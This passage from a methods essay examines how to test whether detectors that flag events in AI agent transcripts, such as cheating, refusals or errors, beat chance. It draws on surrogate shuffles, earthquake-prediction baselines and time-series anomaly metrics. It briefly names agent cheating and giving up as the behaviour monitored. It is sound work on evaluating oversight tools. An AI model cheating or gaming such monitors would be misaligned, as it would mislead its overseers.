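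To be sure of a p-value of 0.05, the analyst therefore needs *N* = 19, which leaves the middle 162 steps of a 200-step transcript. A p-value of 0.01 would need *N* = 99 and leave only two steps. Harris simulated pairs of 300-step series that tended to stay in the same state from one step to the next. At the 0.05 level, the test found a relation in 869 of 1,000 related pairs and in only 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs. Fisher's exact test, which treats the steps as independent, usually found a relation between unrelated series.

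For very short transcripts, the best remedy is to combine several of them. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance* shifts each recording session by its own random amount, calculates one score for all the sessions together and repeats this 10,000 times. Two 15-step transcripts have 15 × 15 = 225 possible combinations of shifts, so the lowest possible p-value falls from 0.067 to 0.004. The result applies only to the whole set, so the evaluator can't tell which transcripts the detector handled well.

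Gap shuffling has a different problem, which is that every surrogate reuses the same gaps. Ten flags have nine gaps, which an analyst can arrange in 362,880 ways, but those nine gaps may be a poor guide to how the detector usually spaces its flags.

Donges and colleagues met this problem with their floods and epidemics. They describe null baselines that draw the gaps between events from a chosen distribution instead of assuming a Poisson process. For earthquakes or armed conflicts, the distribution would include many short gaps and a few very long ones, which produces bursts separated by quiet periods. The analyst must know the distribution from theory or similar systems, or have enough events to estimate it. Shuffling the observed gaps also requires many events. The flood data met none of these conditions, so they settled for random placement.

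Evaluators are in a better position than Donges and colleagues, at least for the flags. Human labels are expensive, but an analyst can run a detector on thousands of unlabelled transcripts and collect as many gaps between flags as needed. Those transcripts need to come from similar tasks and agents, since a detector may space its flags differently on others.

Donges and colleagues suggest another method for events defined by a threshold on a continuous measurement, such as temperature. The analyst generates artificial measurements, called surrogates, with the same spread of values and the same similarity between neighbouring values, then applies the threshold to them. This would suit a detector that scores every step and flags the high scores, because the surrogates would be built from all the scores, not just the flagged ones.

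### Openings and endings

A more serious objection is that transcripts change over time. An agent may begin by reading its instructions and exploring its environment, and finish by checking and submitting its work. A circular shift can move flags from the end of the run to the beginning, where the events they are supposed to catch may never occur. The surrogates then score too low, which makes a useless detector appear to beat chance.

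Suppose all ten events fall in the last 50 steps of a 200-step transcript, and the detector places its 12 flags at random within those 50 steps. Its flags carry no information about the events except that they come late. With a tolerance of one step, the detector catches between five and six events on average. Circular shifts of its flags catch only about 1.4 on average, because most shifts move many of the flags to parts of the transcript without events.

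Liang and colleagues' proof does not cover such cases. It requires that each series keep the same statistical behaviour throughout, that distant parts of a series be nearly independent, and that the score not depend heavily on any short stretch of data. The last condition would be a problem for a transcript with all its events in one burst. To show what can happen when these conditions fail, Liang and colleagues took 100-day series of share prices for the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, starting on separately chosen random dates so that the two series were unrelated. Share prices wander slowly, and the shift test found correlations far too often. It did much better with daily returns, which depend less on the previous day's value.

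Harris's version requires only that the series the analyst slides be steady. If errors become more common late in a run but the detector flags steps at a constant rate, the analyst can slide the flags. When both rates change, Harris's guarantee no longer applies.

Shuffling within stretches deals with the problem. In the example, surrogates that kept all 12 flags in the last 50 steps would catch as many events on average as the real flags, so the detector would no longer appear to beat chance. The analyst still has to decide where the rate changes, and should do so without looking at the hits.

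Swapping flags between transcripts avoids that decision, because the start of one run lines up with the start of another. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several methods on slowly drifting signals and found that session permutation, the same kind of swap, was among the best. Sliding one series along the other was the fallback for researchers with only one recording. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of runs. Three transcripts have only six possible pairings, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.17. Four have 24, which is just enough to reach 0.04. Ten runs of each task, as in UK AISI's 2025 study, give more than three million.

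Session permutation requires sessions of equal length, but cutting every transcript to the length of the shortest removes the endings of the longer ones. An evaluator who cares most about endings could instead align the transcripts at their last steps and cut the beginnings. Runs of the same task may also hit the same obstacle at about the same step, in which case flags from one run will coincide with events in another. This makes the test harder to pass, which is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the detector responded to what happened in a particular run.

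An evaluator who sets the timing of events at random has a better option, the pseudosession method, which The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains. Suppose an evaluator makes tools fail at random steps to test a detector of tool failures. The evaluator can draw new failure schedules by the same random procedure and score the detector's real flags against them. The p-value is valid even if the detector flags far more steps late in the run, because the evaluator knows exactly how the events arose. The method does not work for behaviour that the agent chooses, such as cheating, because no one can draw a new schedule for it.

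### Successes that earn no credit

Surrogates can also make the test too strict. If they keep a pattern that the detector was right to pick up, that pattern won't count in the detector's favour. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports that ordinary shuffling failed to remove spurious slow correlations between brain activity and behaviour, but warns that circular shifts may be too conservative because some slow correlations may be real.

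In an extreme case, an agent gives up halfway through a 200-step transcript and refuses in every later message. A perfect refusal detector flags steps 101 to 200. If the analyst shuffles the flags within each half separately, nothing changes, because no step in the first half is flagged and every step in the second half is. Every surrogate scores as well as the real flags, and the p-value is 1. With circular shifts and a tolerance of one step, only three of the 200 possible shifts match all 100 refusals, so the p-value is 0.015.

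Both results are valid. Circular shifts give the detector credit for finding the point where the agent gave up, and shuffling within halves doesn't. But circular shifts would give the same credit to a detector that flagged the second half of every transcript, whatever the agent did. Swapping flags between runs would expose that detector, provided other agents gave up at different points or not at all.

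The choice of surrogate therefore depends on what the evaluator wants the detector to be able to do. Having a choice also lets the evaluator pick a surrogate that gives a favourable result, which was one of the arguments for random placement. The evaluator can reduce that risk by choosing the surrogate before scoring the detector, and by also reporting results from a second surrogate when the first makes a debatable assumption about drift.

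## The case for comparing with a simple rule

Some statisticians think that beating random flags proves very little, however carefully the analyst constructs them. They would rather test whether a method beats a rule that takes no skill to write. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, use weather forecasts as an analogy. Someone who predicts rain tomorrow whenever it rains today, and a dry day otherwise, will be right fairly often. A meteorologist who can't do better than that is of little use, even if the forecasts are much better than coin tosses.

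The equivalent for earthquakes is the automatic alarm, a rule which predicts that every earthquake above a certain size will be followed by another one nearby within a few weeks. Luen and Stark showed that this rule passes a common significance test, and they concluded that the test was at fault.

### Predicting earthquakes without seismology

Luen and Stark used the Harvard centroid-moment-tensor catalogue, a worldwide list of earthquakes with their times, locations and magnitudes. It contains 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more from 2000 to 2004. After each one, their rule predicted another of at least magnitude 5.5 within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The rule successfully predicted 320 earthquakes.

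Many of these were aftershocks of a larger earthquake, and aftershocks are easy to predict. A stricter version therefore counted an earthquake only if no larger one had struck within 50 kilometres in the previous 21 days. That left 85 successes, about 4% of all the earthquakes.

Luen and Stark kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the earthquakes' times among their locations and magnitudes to find out how many successes chance would produce. They did this 1,000 times for each of two periods and two minimum magnitudes. Other seismologists had already used this surrogate method. The last two columns of the table refer to the stricter version.

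| Period | Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes | Successes | Successes, stricter version | Most successes in 1,000 shuffles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 | below 0.001 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 | below 0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 | below 0.001 |

The rule passed at the 0.05 threshold every time. Its weakest result was for 2004 at magnitude 5.8, where some shuffles produced more successes than the real catalogue.

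The rule, which raises an alarm after every earthquake, uses no knowledge of faults or earthquake physics. It works because earthquakes cluster, and a moderate one is occasionally the foreshock of a larger one. Shuffling the times leaves the earthquakes in the same places but separates foreshocks from their main shocks, so the shuffled catalogues contain fewer such pairs.

The rule would have looked even better against a cruder null baseline that scattered the earthquakes uniformly. The alarms for 2000 to 2004 at magnitude 5.5 covered at most 0.036% of the study's space and time, so on average fewer than one of the 2,013 earthquakes would have fallen within an alarm.

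In *VAN earthquake predictions*, Kagan (1996) had already compared an automatic alarm with VAN, a method of predicting earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground. Kagan tested 28 VAN predictions from 1987 to 1989, and seven earthquakes matched them. When he shuffled the earthquakes' times, an average of 3.26 matched. Seven or more matched in 3.6% of the shuffles, so VAN passed the test.

Kagan then declared an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the Greek catalogue, without using any electrical measurements. These alarms also had seven successes, against 2.20 expected by chance, with a p-value of 0.4%. The comparison was not entirely fair to VAN, because Kagan's rule raised more alarms and he had briefly experimented with its two adjustable parameters. But VAN had at least six adjustable parameters, and its proponents had revised the rules after the earthquakes.

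Simple alarms are also hard to beat with more complex statistical models. *Earthquake prediction*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, tested a popular five-parameter model of earthquake clustering on a catalogue from Southern California. It found that the model's predictions were only slightly better than those of one-parameter alarms based on the magnitude of the last earthquake.

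### Randomise the events or the flags?

The shuffle Luen and Stark discuss, like many tests in seismology, randomises the earthquakes and keeps the alarms fixed. They think this is a mistake, because different earthquakes would have led to different predictions. Suppose an earthquake in March triggered an alarm, and the shuffle moves that earthquake to October. The rule would now have raised the alarm in October, but the test leaves it in March. The shuffled scores therefore show how well a forecaster who ignored earthquakes would do, which is easy to beat.

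They compare the mistake with one people make in the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door to show that the prize is not behind it. Some people answer wrongly because they assume that the host's choice of door doesn't depend on where the prize is.

To test the rule fairly, the analyst would have to rerun it on artificial earthquakes that cluster realistically. Rerunning it on every shuffled catalogue is not enough, because shuffling removes the clusters and the rule would still do better on the real catalogue. A circular shift of the alarms keeps the clusters but does not rerun the rule. The real alarms would still have an advantage, because they begin just after an earthquake, when another is more likely, and most shifted alarms do not. Luen and Stark doubt that there is enough data on large earthquakes to decide which model should produce the artificial ones.

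Some seismologists instead delete foreshocks and aftershocks from the catalogue and treat the remaining earthquakes as a Poisson process. When Kagan tried this on the VAN predictions, the p-value was 3.3% or 35%, depending on how long after an earthquake he counted later ones as its aftershocks. *Earthquake prediction* also reports that catalogues cleaned this way still do not follow a Poisson process.

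In *A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions*, Stark (1996) prefers to hold the earthquakes fixed and compare a prediction method with random predictors. One of these is the semi-automatic alarm, in which the analyst tosses a biased coin after each earthquake and raises an alarm only if it lands heads. The coin is then the only source of chance in the test, and the analyst knows its probability of heads.

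In the lecture slides *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, Stark argues that scientists can draw sound conclusions from randomness they create themselves, for example by assigning patients to treatments at random. When they invent a probability model for data from a process they did not randomize, their conclusions are only as reliable as the model. Rejecting an unreasonable model is unsurprising and is not evidence for whatever the scientist hoped to show.

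Scattering random flags over a transcript also holds the events fixed, so it meets part of Stark's requirement. But Luen and Stark call the equivalent test in seismology a straw man, because random predictions that use no information about past earthquakes can't exploit clustering. In the 200-step example, where 12 flags caught five of ten events, randomising the events as well as the flags made little difference. The information used to place the random flags matters more. Stark's semi-automatic alarms use the time of the last earthquake, so a method must offer something more to beat them.

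### From forecasting to detection

The argument about fixed predictions applies less well to detectors. A forecaster must predict an event before it happens, but a detector can read the finished transcript, including the event itself, so its flags should change when the events change. If an evaluator rejects the hypothesis that flags and events are unrelated, the flags probably carry some information about the events. In seismology, the same result may only mean that the forecaster based predictions on the previous earthquake.

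But the information may be very easy to get. Suppose that eight of the ten events in the 200-step transcript are commands that returned an error message, and the other two are mistakes in the agent's reasoning. The agent apologises in the step after each error message, and a detector flags the eight apologies. With a tolerance of one step, it catches eight of the ten events. Eight flags placed at random would do that about once in a million attempts. The detector would probably also beat surrogates that keep the clustering, because its flags do line up with the events. An evaluator could have caught the same eight events by searching for error messages.

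The tolerance window makes such success easier for a detector than for an earthquake rule. The automatic earthquake alarm succeeds only if another earthquake follows, so it depends on earthquakes clustering. A tolerance window normally extends in both directions, so a flag just after an error counts as catching it, even if no other error follows. If errors also come in quick succession, the same flag may catch the next one too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a group of AI agents went wrong, includes a score that accepts any answer within a fixed number of steps of the labelled one.

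A detector that flags the aftermath of an error can still be useful, because a person who opens the transcript at the apology will see the error immediately above it. But an evaluator who pays for a language model to read every transcript presumably wants it to find the two mistakes in reasoning. Comparing the detector with a search for error messages would show that the detector had found neither.

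### Rules for transcripts

The closest equivalent of the automatic alarm is a rule that flags the step after every tool error. Other rules could flag the last step, the longest step, or every step that contains a word from a short list. Each uses a different regularity, and an evaluator can apply any of them in a few lines of code.

A rule that always chooses the last step can be hard to beat. Naagarajan and Streif compared their method for finding the step where an agent failed with rules that always choose the first, middle or last step. On retail customer-service tasks, their detector found the labelled step in 12% of failed runs, while the last-step rule found it in 96%. Across the three sets of runs in which agents mostly failed by giving up, the last-step rule was right between 67% and 96% of the time.

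The last-step rule succeeded because of how the failures were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' actions on a fresh database to find the first action that made the task impossible to complete. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. When they scored only failures with a verified step, the best position rule did little better than choosing a step at random. A detector that loses to the last-step rule on the full set may therefore be looking for the cause of the failure, while the labels mostly mark where the agent gave up. A comparison with random steps would not have revealed this.

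Position also matters when the labels come from people. Who&When is a collection of failed runs by groups of AI agents, in which people labelled the step that caused each failure. On its 58 hand-crafted runs, choosing a step at random is right 4.2% of the time, and always choosing the last step, without reading the transcript, is right 12.1% of the time. The best method in the paper that introduced the collection scored 8.6%, about twice as high as chance but lower than the last-step rule.

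Some later methods do much better. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results on Who&When with the best position rule, and six were clearly ahead of it. The strongest was right 51.6% of the time on a set of automatically generated runs, where always choosing the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Random choice is still used as a baseline. *StepFinder* (2026), which describes another method of finding the step responsible for a failure, compares its method with a randomly chosen step, as a lower bound, and with several methods that use language models.

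The evidence for length comes from whole answers rather than single steps. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways of detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, in answers to factual questions. Semantic entropy, an established method, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. It had an average AUROC of 0.773 on answers from a Llama model. Measuring only how much the answers differed in length gave 0.751, slightly better than Eigenscore, a method that examines the model's internal activations. Using the length of a single answer gave 0.671.

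*HalluCXR* (2026) found an even smaller gap in AI interpretations of chest X-rays. A statistical model that used length, confidence and two features of the query predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.858, while length alone gave 0.843. Comparing the full model only with guessing would not have shown that the other three features added almost nothing.

Keyword rules vary widely in how well they work. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a search for phrases suggesting that an agent had given up distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.594, even though giving up was the most common kind of failure. A weak result like this is still worth reporting because it counters the suspicion that a detector only recognises stock phrases.

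### What a rule leaves unsettled

Comparing a detector with a simple rule gives the evaluator a second score, but not the probability that a difference between the scores would arise by chance. If the detector catches five events and the rule catches four, the difference could easily be luck. Jackson argues in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* that a prediction normally implies a temporary increase in the chance of an earthquake, so testing it requires a null hypothesis that states the normal chance. Luen and Stark reply that the details of such hypotheses are hard to justify and that the usual ones contradict what seismologists know about earthquake clustering.

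The semi-automatic alarm lets the analyst get a probability without modelling the events. Suppose the 200-step transcript contains 24 error messages, and the simple rule flags the step after each one. Six of the ten events lie within one step of these flags, each near a different flag. The analyst picks 12 of the 24 flags at random, to match the detector's 12, and counts the hits. These random picks catch three events on average, and five or more 7.7% of the time. The detector's five hits had a p-value of 0.015 against flags placed at random anywhere in the transcript, but they are not significant against this baseline.

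An analyst who can't match the number of flags in this way can instead plot the share of events missed against the share of the transcript covered by flags. Seismologists call the equivalent plot a Molchan diagram, and *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) presents a significance test based on it. For a single set of alarms, the test uses the cumulative binomial distribution, so it still depends on assumptions about chance.

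People can also disagree about which rule to use. An evaluator who wants the detector to pass can choose a weak rule, and a critic can try dozens until one beats the detector. The same rule may work in one setting and fail in another. On Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work for longer, transcript length separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.740. On the retail tasks, the AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing.

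Naagarajan and Streif deal with part of this problem by choosing the best of their three position rules on a random half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. They average the results over many random splits. This prevents a rule from looking good only because they picked it on the runs used to judge it. The method does not determine which rules should be candidates, and allowing more kinds of position rule raised the score to beat on Who&When.

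Even with an agreed rule, the evaluator needs a way to judge the difference between two scores. On the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs, a text-based detector found the right step in ten and the last-step rule found it in seven. The detector was also right in those seven, so the whole difference came from three runs. Naagarajan and Streif report a p-value for this difference of 0.044 from one test and 0.125 from another.

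The second figure comes from McNemar's test, which ignores the runs where both methods were right or both were wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of the other three runs would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the detector with probability 1/8, or 0.125. The first figure comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 58 runs from the original 58, with replacement, and recalculates the difference. The detector's advantage disappears only when a draw leaves out all three runs that favoured it, which occurs about 4.6% of the time. Three runs are very little evidence, and McNemar's test reflects this better.

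McNemar's test would need at least five runs where the detector and the simple rule disagree, all favouring the detector, to give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. It also assumes that the outcomes are independent. That is reasonable for separate runs, but applying the test to events within one transcript may count the same success several times. If the five events that only the detector caught were five retries of one failed command, the p-value of 0.03 would mean very little.

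## The case for running a random detector through the same scoring

Five retries of one failed command are arguably a single event, and some scoring rules count them that way. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as faults in a water plant's sensor readings, used a rule of this kind for years before they found that random numbers could get nearly perfect scores under it. Some concluded that the score expected by chance depends on the scoring rule as much as on the data. In their view, an evaluator should score a detector that flags at random in exactly the same way as the real one before deciding whether the real score is good.

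The hit-count formula gives the chance level for one simple scoring rule, but scoring a random detector gives it for any rule an evaluator can run on a computer, including rules too complicated for a formula.

### One flag for a whole episode

Anomalies often last for many steps, so the labels mark episodes, runs of consecutive steps that count as one occurrence. Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any step of an episode, the analyst treats every step of that episode as flagged. The analyst then calculates precision, recall and F1 over individual steps. As *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains, the rationale was that one alert during a fault is enough for someone to act on.

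Suppose a record has 1,000 steps and two episodes of 50 steps each, and a random detector flags each step with probability 0.05. It flags about 50 steps, five of them inside the episodes and 45 outside. It misses an episode only if it flags none of the 50 steps, so it catches each one with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

F1 is easiest to calculate from counts:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of event steps that count as flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of event steps missed. Without adjustment, the random detector has 5 true positives, 45 false alarms and 95 misses, and its F1 is 0.07. With adjustment, about 92 of the 100 event steps count as flagged on average, while the false alarms stay at 45. F1 rises to 0.78, although the flags are the same.

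Random flags score higher when episodes are longer. If the 1,000-step record and its episodes were ten times as long, random flags on 1% of steps would have a 99% chance of catching each episode and would score about 0.95. If the original record instead had 20 episodes of five steps each, random flags on 5% of steps would score about 0.27.

Kim and colleagues compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for each method and for the random scores.

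| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best of seven methods, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best of seven methods, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

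With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, whose episodes average only 90 steps, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets. The MSL results are the most worrying because methods that seemed to find over 90% of the anomalies were barely better than random once Kim and colleagues removed the adjustment.

The unadjusted random scores are also nonzero. They are almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every step, because the best threshold for random scores flags nearly every step.

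### Stricter ways to count an episode

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which adjusts an episode only if the detector has flagged more than K% of its steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another, in which the first flag must come within a set number of steps of the episode's start. The paper recommends a composite F1, which combines recall counted by episode with precision counted by step, when one warning per episode is enough. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark for industrial use, describes a rule that counts each episode once, however long it lasts.

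The table applies these rules to the same random flags on the 1,000-step record, using average counts.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Flag required in the first five steps | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Composite F1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Each episode counts once | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

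Point adjustment fails mainly because it inflates precision. A random flag that lands inside a 50-step episode counts as 50 correct steps, while one that lands outside any episode counts as only one false alarm. Counting each episode once removes this imbalance and still gives full credit for an episode that is flagged only once.

Random flags score poorly under PA%K too, but so can a good detector. A detector that flags exactly one step of each episode and nothing else does all that an engineer needs, yet its F1 under PA%K with K = 20 is 0.04, lower than the random detector's. Low scores for random flags are therefore not enough reason to choose a metric.

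### Testing the replacement metrics

Researchers have proposed many replacements for point adjustment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, scored four real detectors and three kinds of random detector on more than 20 metrics. On one, the area under the precision-recall curve, the real detectors averaged 0.714 and the random ones 0.057. On another, which measures how far flags are from anomalies in time, the real detectors averaged 0.904, which would look excellent without the random detectors' average of 0.896 for comparison.

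In July 2026, Lyu published *Did We Actually Fix It?*, a larger stress test of how often a detector with no skill could match the best real ones. The main benchmark of the six it used was the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series, each with one episode that typically takes up 0.34% of the steps. The other five covered servers, spacecraft and other systems, with typical event rates between 2% and 10%, although one had only a single series.

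For each series, Lyu generated 41 uninformed sets of scores. Ten were independent noise, and ten were random walks, in which each score is the previous one plus a random change. The rest were single spikes at random places, regular spikes and one set with the same score throughout. A metric failed on a series if any uninformed set reached at least 90% of the best result among six real detectors. Lyu called a metric "gameable" if it failed on at least a quarter of the series.

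None of the replacement metrics was gameable on any benchmark with a single uninformed run. The results changed when Lyu took the best of several runs, as researchers sometimes do when they try several random seeds and report the highest score. The table gives the share of UCR series on which each metric failed.

| Metric | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
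| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for flags that are close in time to an episode. VUS (volume under the surface) averages the area under a ROC or precision-recall curve over a range of tolerance windows. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same software package, but with the best of 41 runs, VUS-ROC failed on 131 series where VUS-PR did not, and the reverse never happened.

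Picking the best of only three random runs was enough to game affiliation F1. The metric penalises misplaced flags very little, so a detector whose flags were off by four times the typical episode length still scored about as well as the best real detectors. With 41 runs, affiliation F1 failed on more series than point adjustment, which failed on about 76%.

The pattern was similar on two spacecraft benchmarks, but there were exceptions. On the server benchmark, SMD, the real detectors were strong enough that even the best of 41 runs rarely matched them. On the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), VUS-PR failed on 25% of series and PA%K on up to 29%. No metric was safe on every benchmark, and Lyu recommends checking on one's own data.

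The single-run results are less reassuring than they seem, because Lyu asked whether luck could match the best real detectors, while an evaluator usually wants to know whether a particular detector beats luck at all. Independent noise typically had an affiliation F1 of 0.75 on the UCR series, so a score of 0.75 would be no evidence that a detector beats chance, even if its developer had run it only once.

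### Reporting the best of several attempts

Developers of transcript detectors can usually make several attempts without varying the random seed. They can rewrite the prompt, change the model or move the threshold, then keep the version that scores best on the labelled transcripts. A fair test compares that version with the best of an equal number of random detectors.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated how well the best of several random guessers would do on multiple-choice questions, as a baseline for language models. A single random guesser gets 50% of two-choice questions right on average, but if ten guessers each answer 100 questions, the best of the ten gets 57.5% right on average. To get a p-value, an analyst can apply the correction that Schelter and colleagues used for seizure prediction.

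Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts for each of six small language models on 16 tasks. In 255 of their 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it did not beat the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were prompts.

The correction for picking the best of several prompts is large when transcripts contain few events. In the earlier 200-step example, a random detector with 12 flags caught 1.66 of the ten events on average, but the best of ten such detectors would catch about 3.6. An evaluator can avoid the correction by choosing the prompt on one set of transcripts and scoring it once on another, where the ordinary chance level applies.

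### Rare events and the two kinds of curve

A detector that scores every step flags different steps at different thresholds. A ROC curve shows, across thresholds, recall against the share of non-event steps flagged, and AUROC is the area under that curve. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random detector's expected area under the ROC curve is 0.5 whatever the event rate, but its expected area under the precision-recall curve equals the event rate, which is 0.005 if one step in 200 is an event.

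Repeated attempts are less likely to produce a high score on precision-recall measures than on AUROC, partly because a random detector starts from a lower score and partly because a high score takes much more luck. Suppose a 1,000-step transcript has one event, and a detector gives every step a random score. AUROC is then the fraction of the other steps that score lower than the event. It reaches 0.9 if the event ranks in the top 100, which happens one time in ten. Over ten runs, the probability that at least one reaches 0.9 is 0.65.

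With one event, the area under the precision-recall curve (calculated as average precision) is 1 divided by the event's rank. A random detector scores 0.5 or higher only if it ranks the event first or second, which happens one time in 500. The chance of this happening at least once in ten runs is only about 2%. A few dozen false alarms ranked above the event greatly reduce precision but hardly affect AUROC, because the other 999 steps are all non-events.

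*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found the same instability in simulations. It scored 100 sets of random predictions at each of many event rates, and single runs reached an AUROC of about 0.75. F1 varied much less, with a standard deviation usually below 0.05.

Precision-recall area is not always the better measure. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the two measures weight mistakes differently. Correcting a misranked pair of neighbouring cases improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is ranked, but improves precision-recall area more if the pair has high scores. Precision-recall area therefore suits an evaluator who will read only the top few flags better than one who must not miss anything.

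McDermott and colleagues also showed that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. If cheating is common on coding tasks and rare on research tasks, an evaluator who picks a detector this way may get one that works well mainly on coding tasks.

### Scoring transcript detectors

Some detectors mark a whole transcript if they flag any of its steps. This is point adjustment on a larger scale, and the chance level depends on the transcript's length. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of steps at random will mark 63% of transcripts without the behaviour if they have 100 steps, and nearly all of them if they have 800. Most of UK AISI's cybersecurity transcripts had between 100 and 800 steps.

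Length can also make a useless detector look informative. Suppose that runs with cheating last 400 steps, honest runs last 100, and a detector flags 0.5% of steps at random. It will flag at least one step in 87% of the cheating runs and 39% of the honest ones. Shuffling its verdicts among the transcripts would suggest that it works, because the verdicts are related to cheating through length. Running a random detector through the same scoring would produce the same gap, so we could tell that the gap came from length.

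Scoring by first detection improves on point adjustment, but it still needs a random control. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced NAB in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. It draws a window around each anomaly and counts only the earliest flag inside it. Earlier flags score higher, and false alarms reduce the score. Lavin and Ahmad warned that very large windows would regularly reward random detections, and they limited the windows to 10% of each file in total.

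Lavin and Ahmad also ran a random detector through the whole scoring procedure. It scored 16.8, while the three main detectors scored 35.7, 47.1 and 64.7. They had set the weights so that random flags on 10% of the data would average zero, but the procedure also picks the best threshold for each detector, which raised the random detector's score too. An evaluator who chooses a confidence cutoff after seeing the labels should also give the random detector its best cutoff, because holding it to a fixed one would make the real detector look better than it is.

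Even with that control, the metric may be poor. In later experiments by Yang and colleagues, which used other detectors and data, the NAB score averaged 0.297 for real detectors and 0.293 for random ones.

Wide tolerance windows raise the chance level quickly. If a random detector flags 5% of steps, it catches a one-step event 14% of the time with a tolerance of one step on either side. With a tolerance of five steps it catches 43%, and with ten steps 66%. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the same effect in VUS and corrects for it by subtracting the random detector's expected score:

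adjusted score = (score − chance score)/(best possible score − chance score).

The adjusted score is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a perfect detector. In the 1,000-step example, an F1 of 0.85 under point adjustment would become (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. This rescaling makes scores with different windows easier to compare, but it removes only the average effect of luck. The evaluator still needs the full spread of random scores to find out whether 0.32 could be luck.

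### Which random detector?

Independent random flags are good for finding lenient metrics, but they can miss some. In Lyu's tests, the uninformed scores that did best on AUROC were random walks, and independent noise would have made AUROC look safe. Over a 100-step episode, independent scores average out, and AUROC stays within a few hundredths of 0.5. A random walk changes slowly, so its scores tend to be high or low across the whole episode, almost as if the episode were the single event in the earlier calculation.

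For the same reason, independent flags are the wrong null baseline for a detector whose flags cluster. In the 1,000-step example, 50 independent flags catch each episode with probability 0.92. If the detector places its 50 flags in five random bursts of ten, that probability falls to about 0.26, and F1 under point adjustment is usually far below 0.78. Such a detector could score 0.6 and seem worse than chance when it is probably better. Yang and colleagues included a random detector that flags in bursts of five to 15 points, but they did not model the bursts on any particular detector. For a significance test, an evaluator can make surrogates from the real detector's flags and run them through the same scoring.

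## Whether events in AI transcripts depend on one another

The disagreement between random placement and surrogates is partly over an empirical question, whether the events in a transcript occur independently. Researchers have begun to study this in AI agents, though almost entirely for errors rather than refusals or cheating. Errors within a run seem to depend on one another in many settings, but only some of the studies measured the dependence directly.

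### How one event leads to another

A language model generates each step of a transcript from the steps before it. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 40 that a file doesn't exist, that conclusion is part of its input from step 41 onward, until the agent corrects it or the software drops it from the context.

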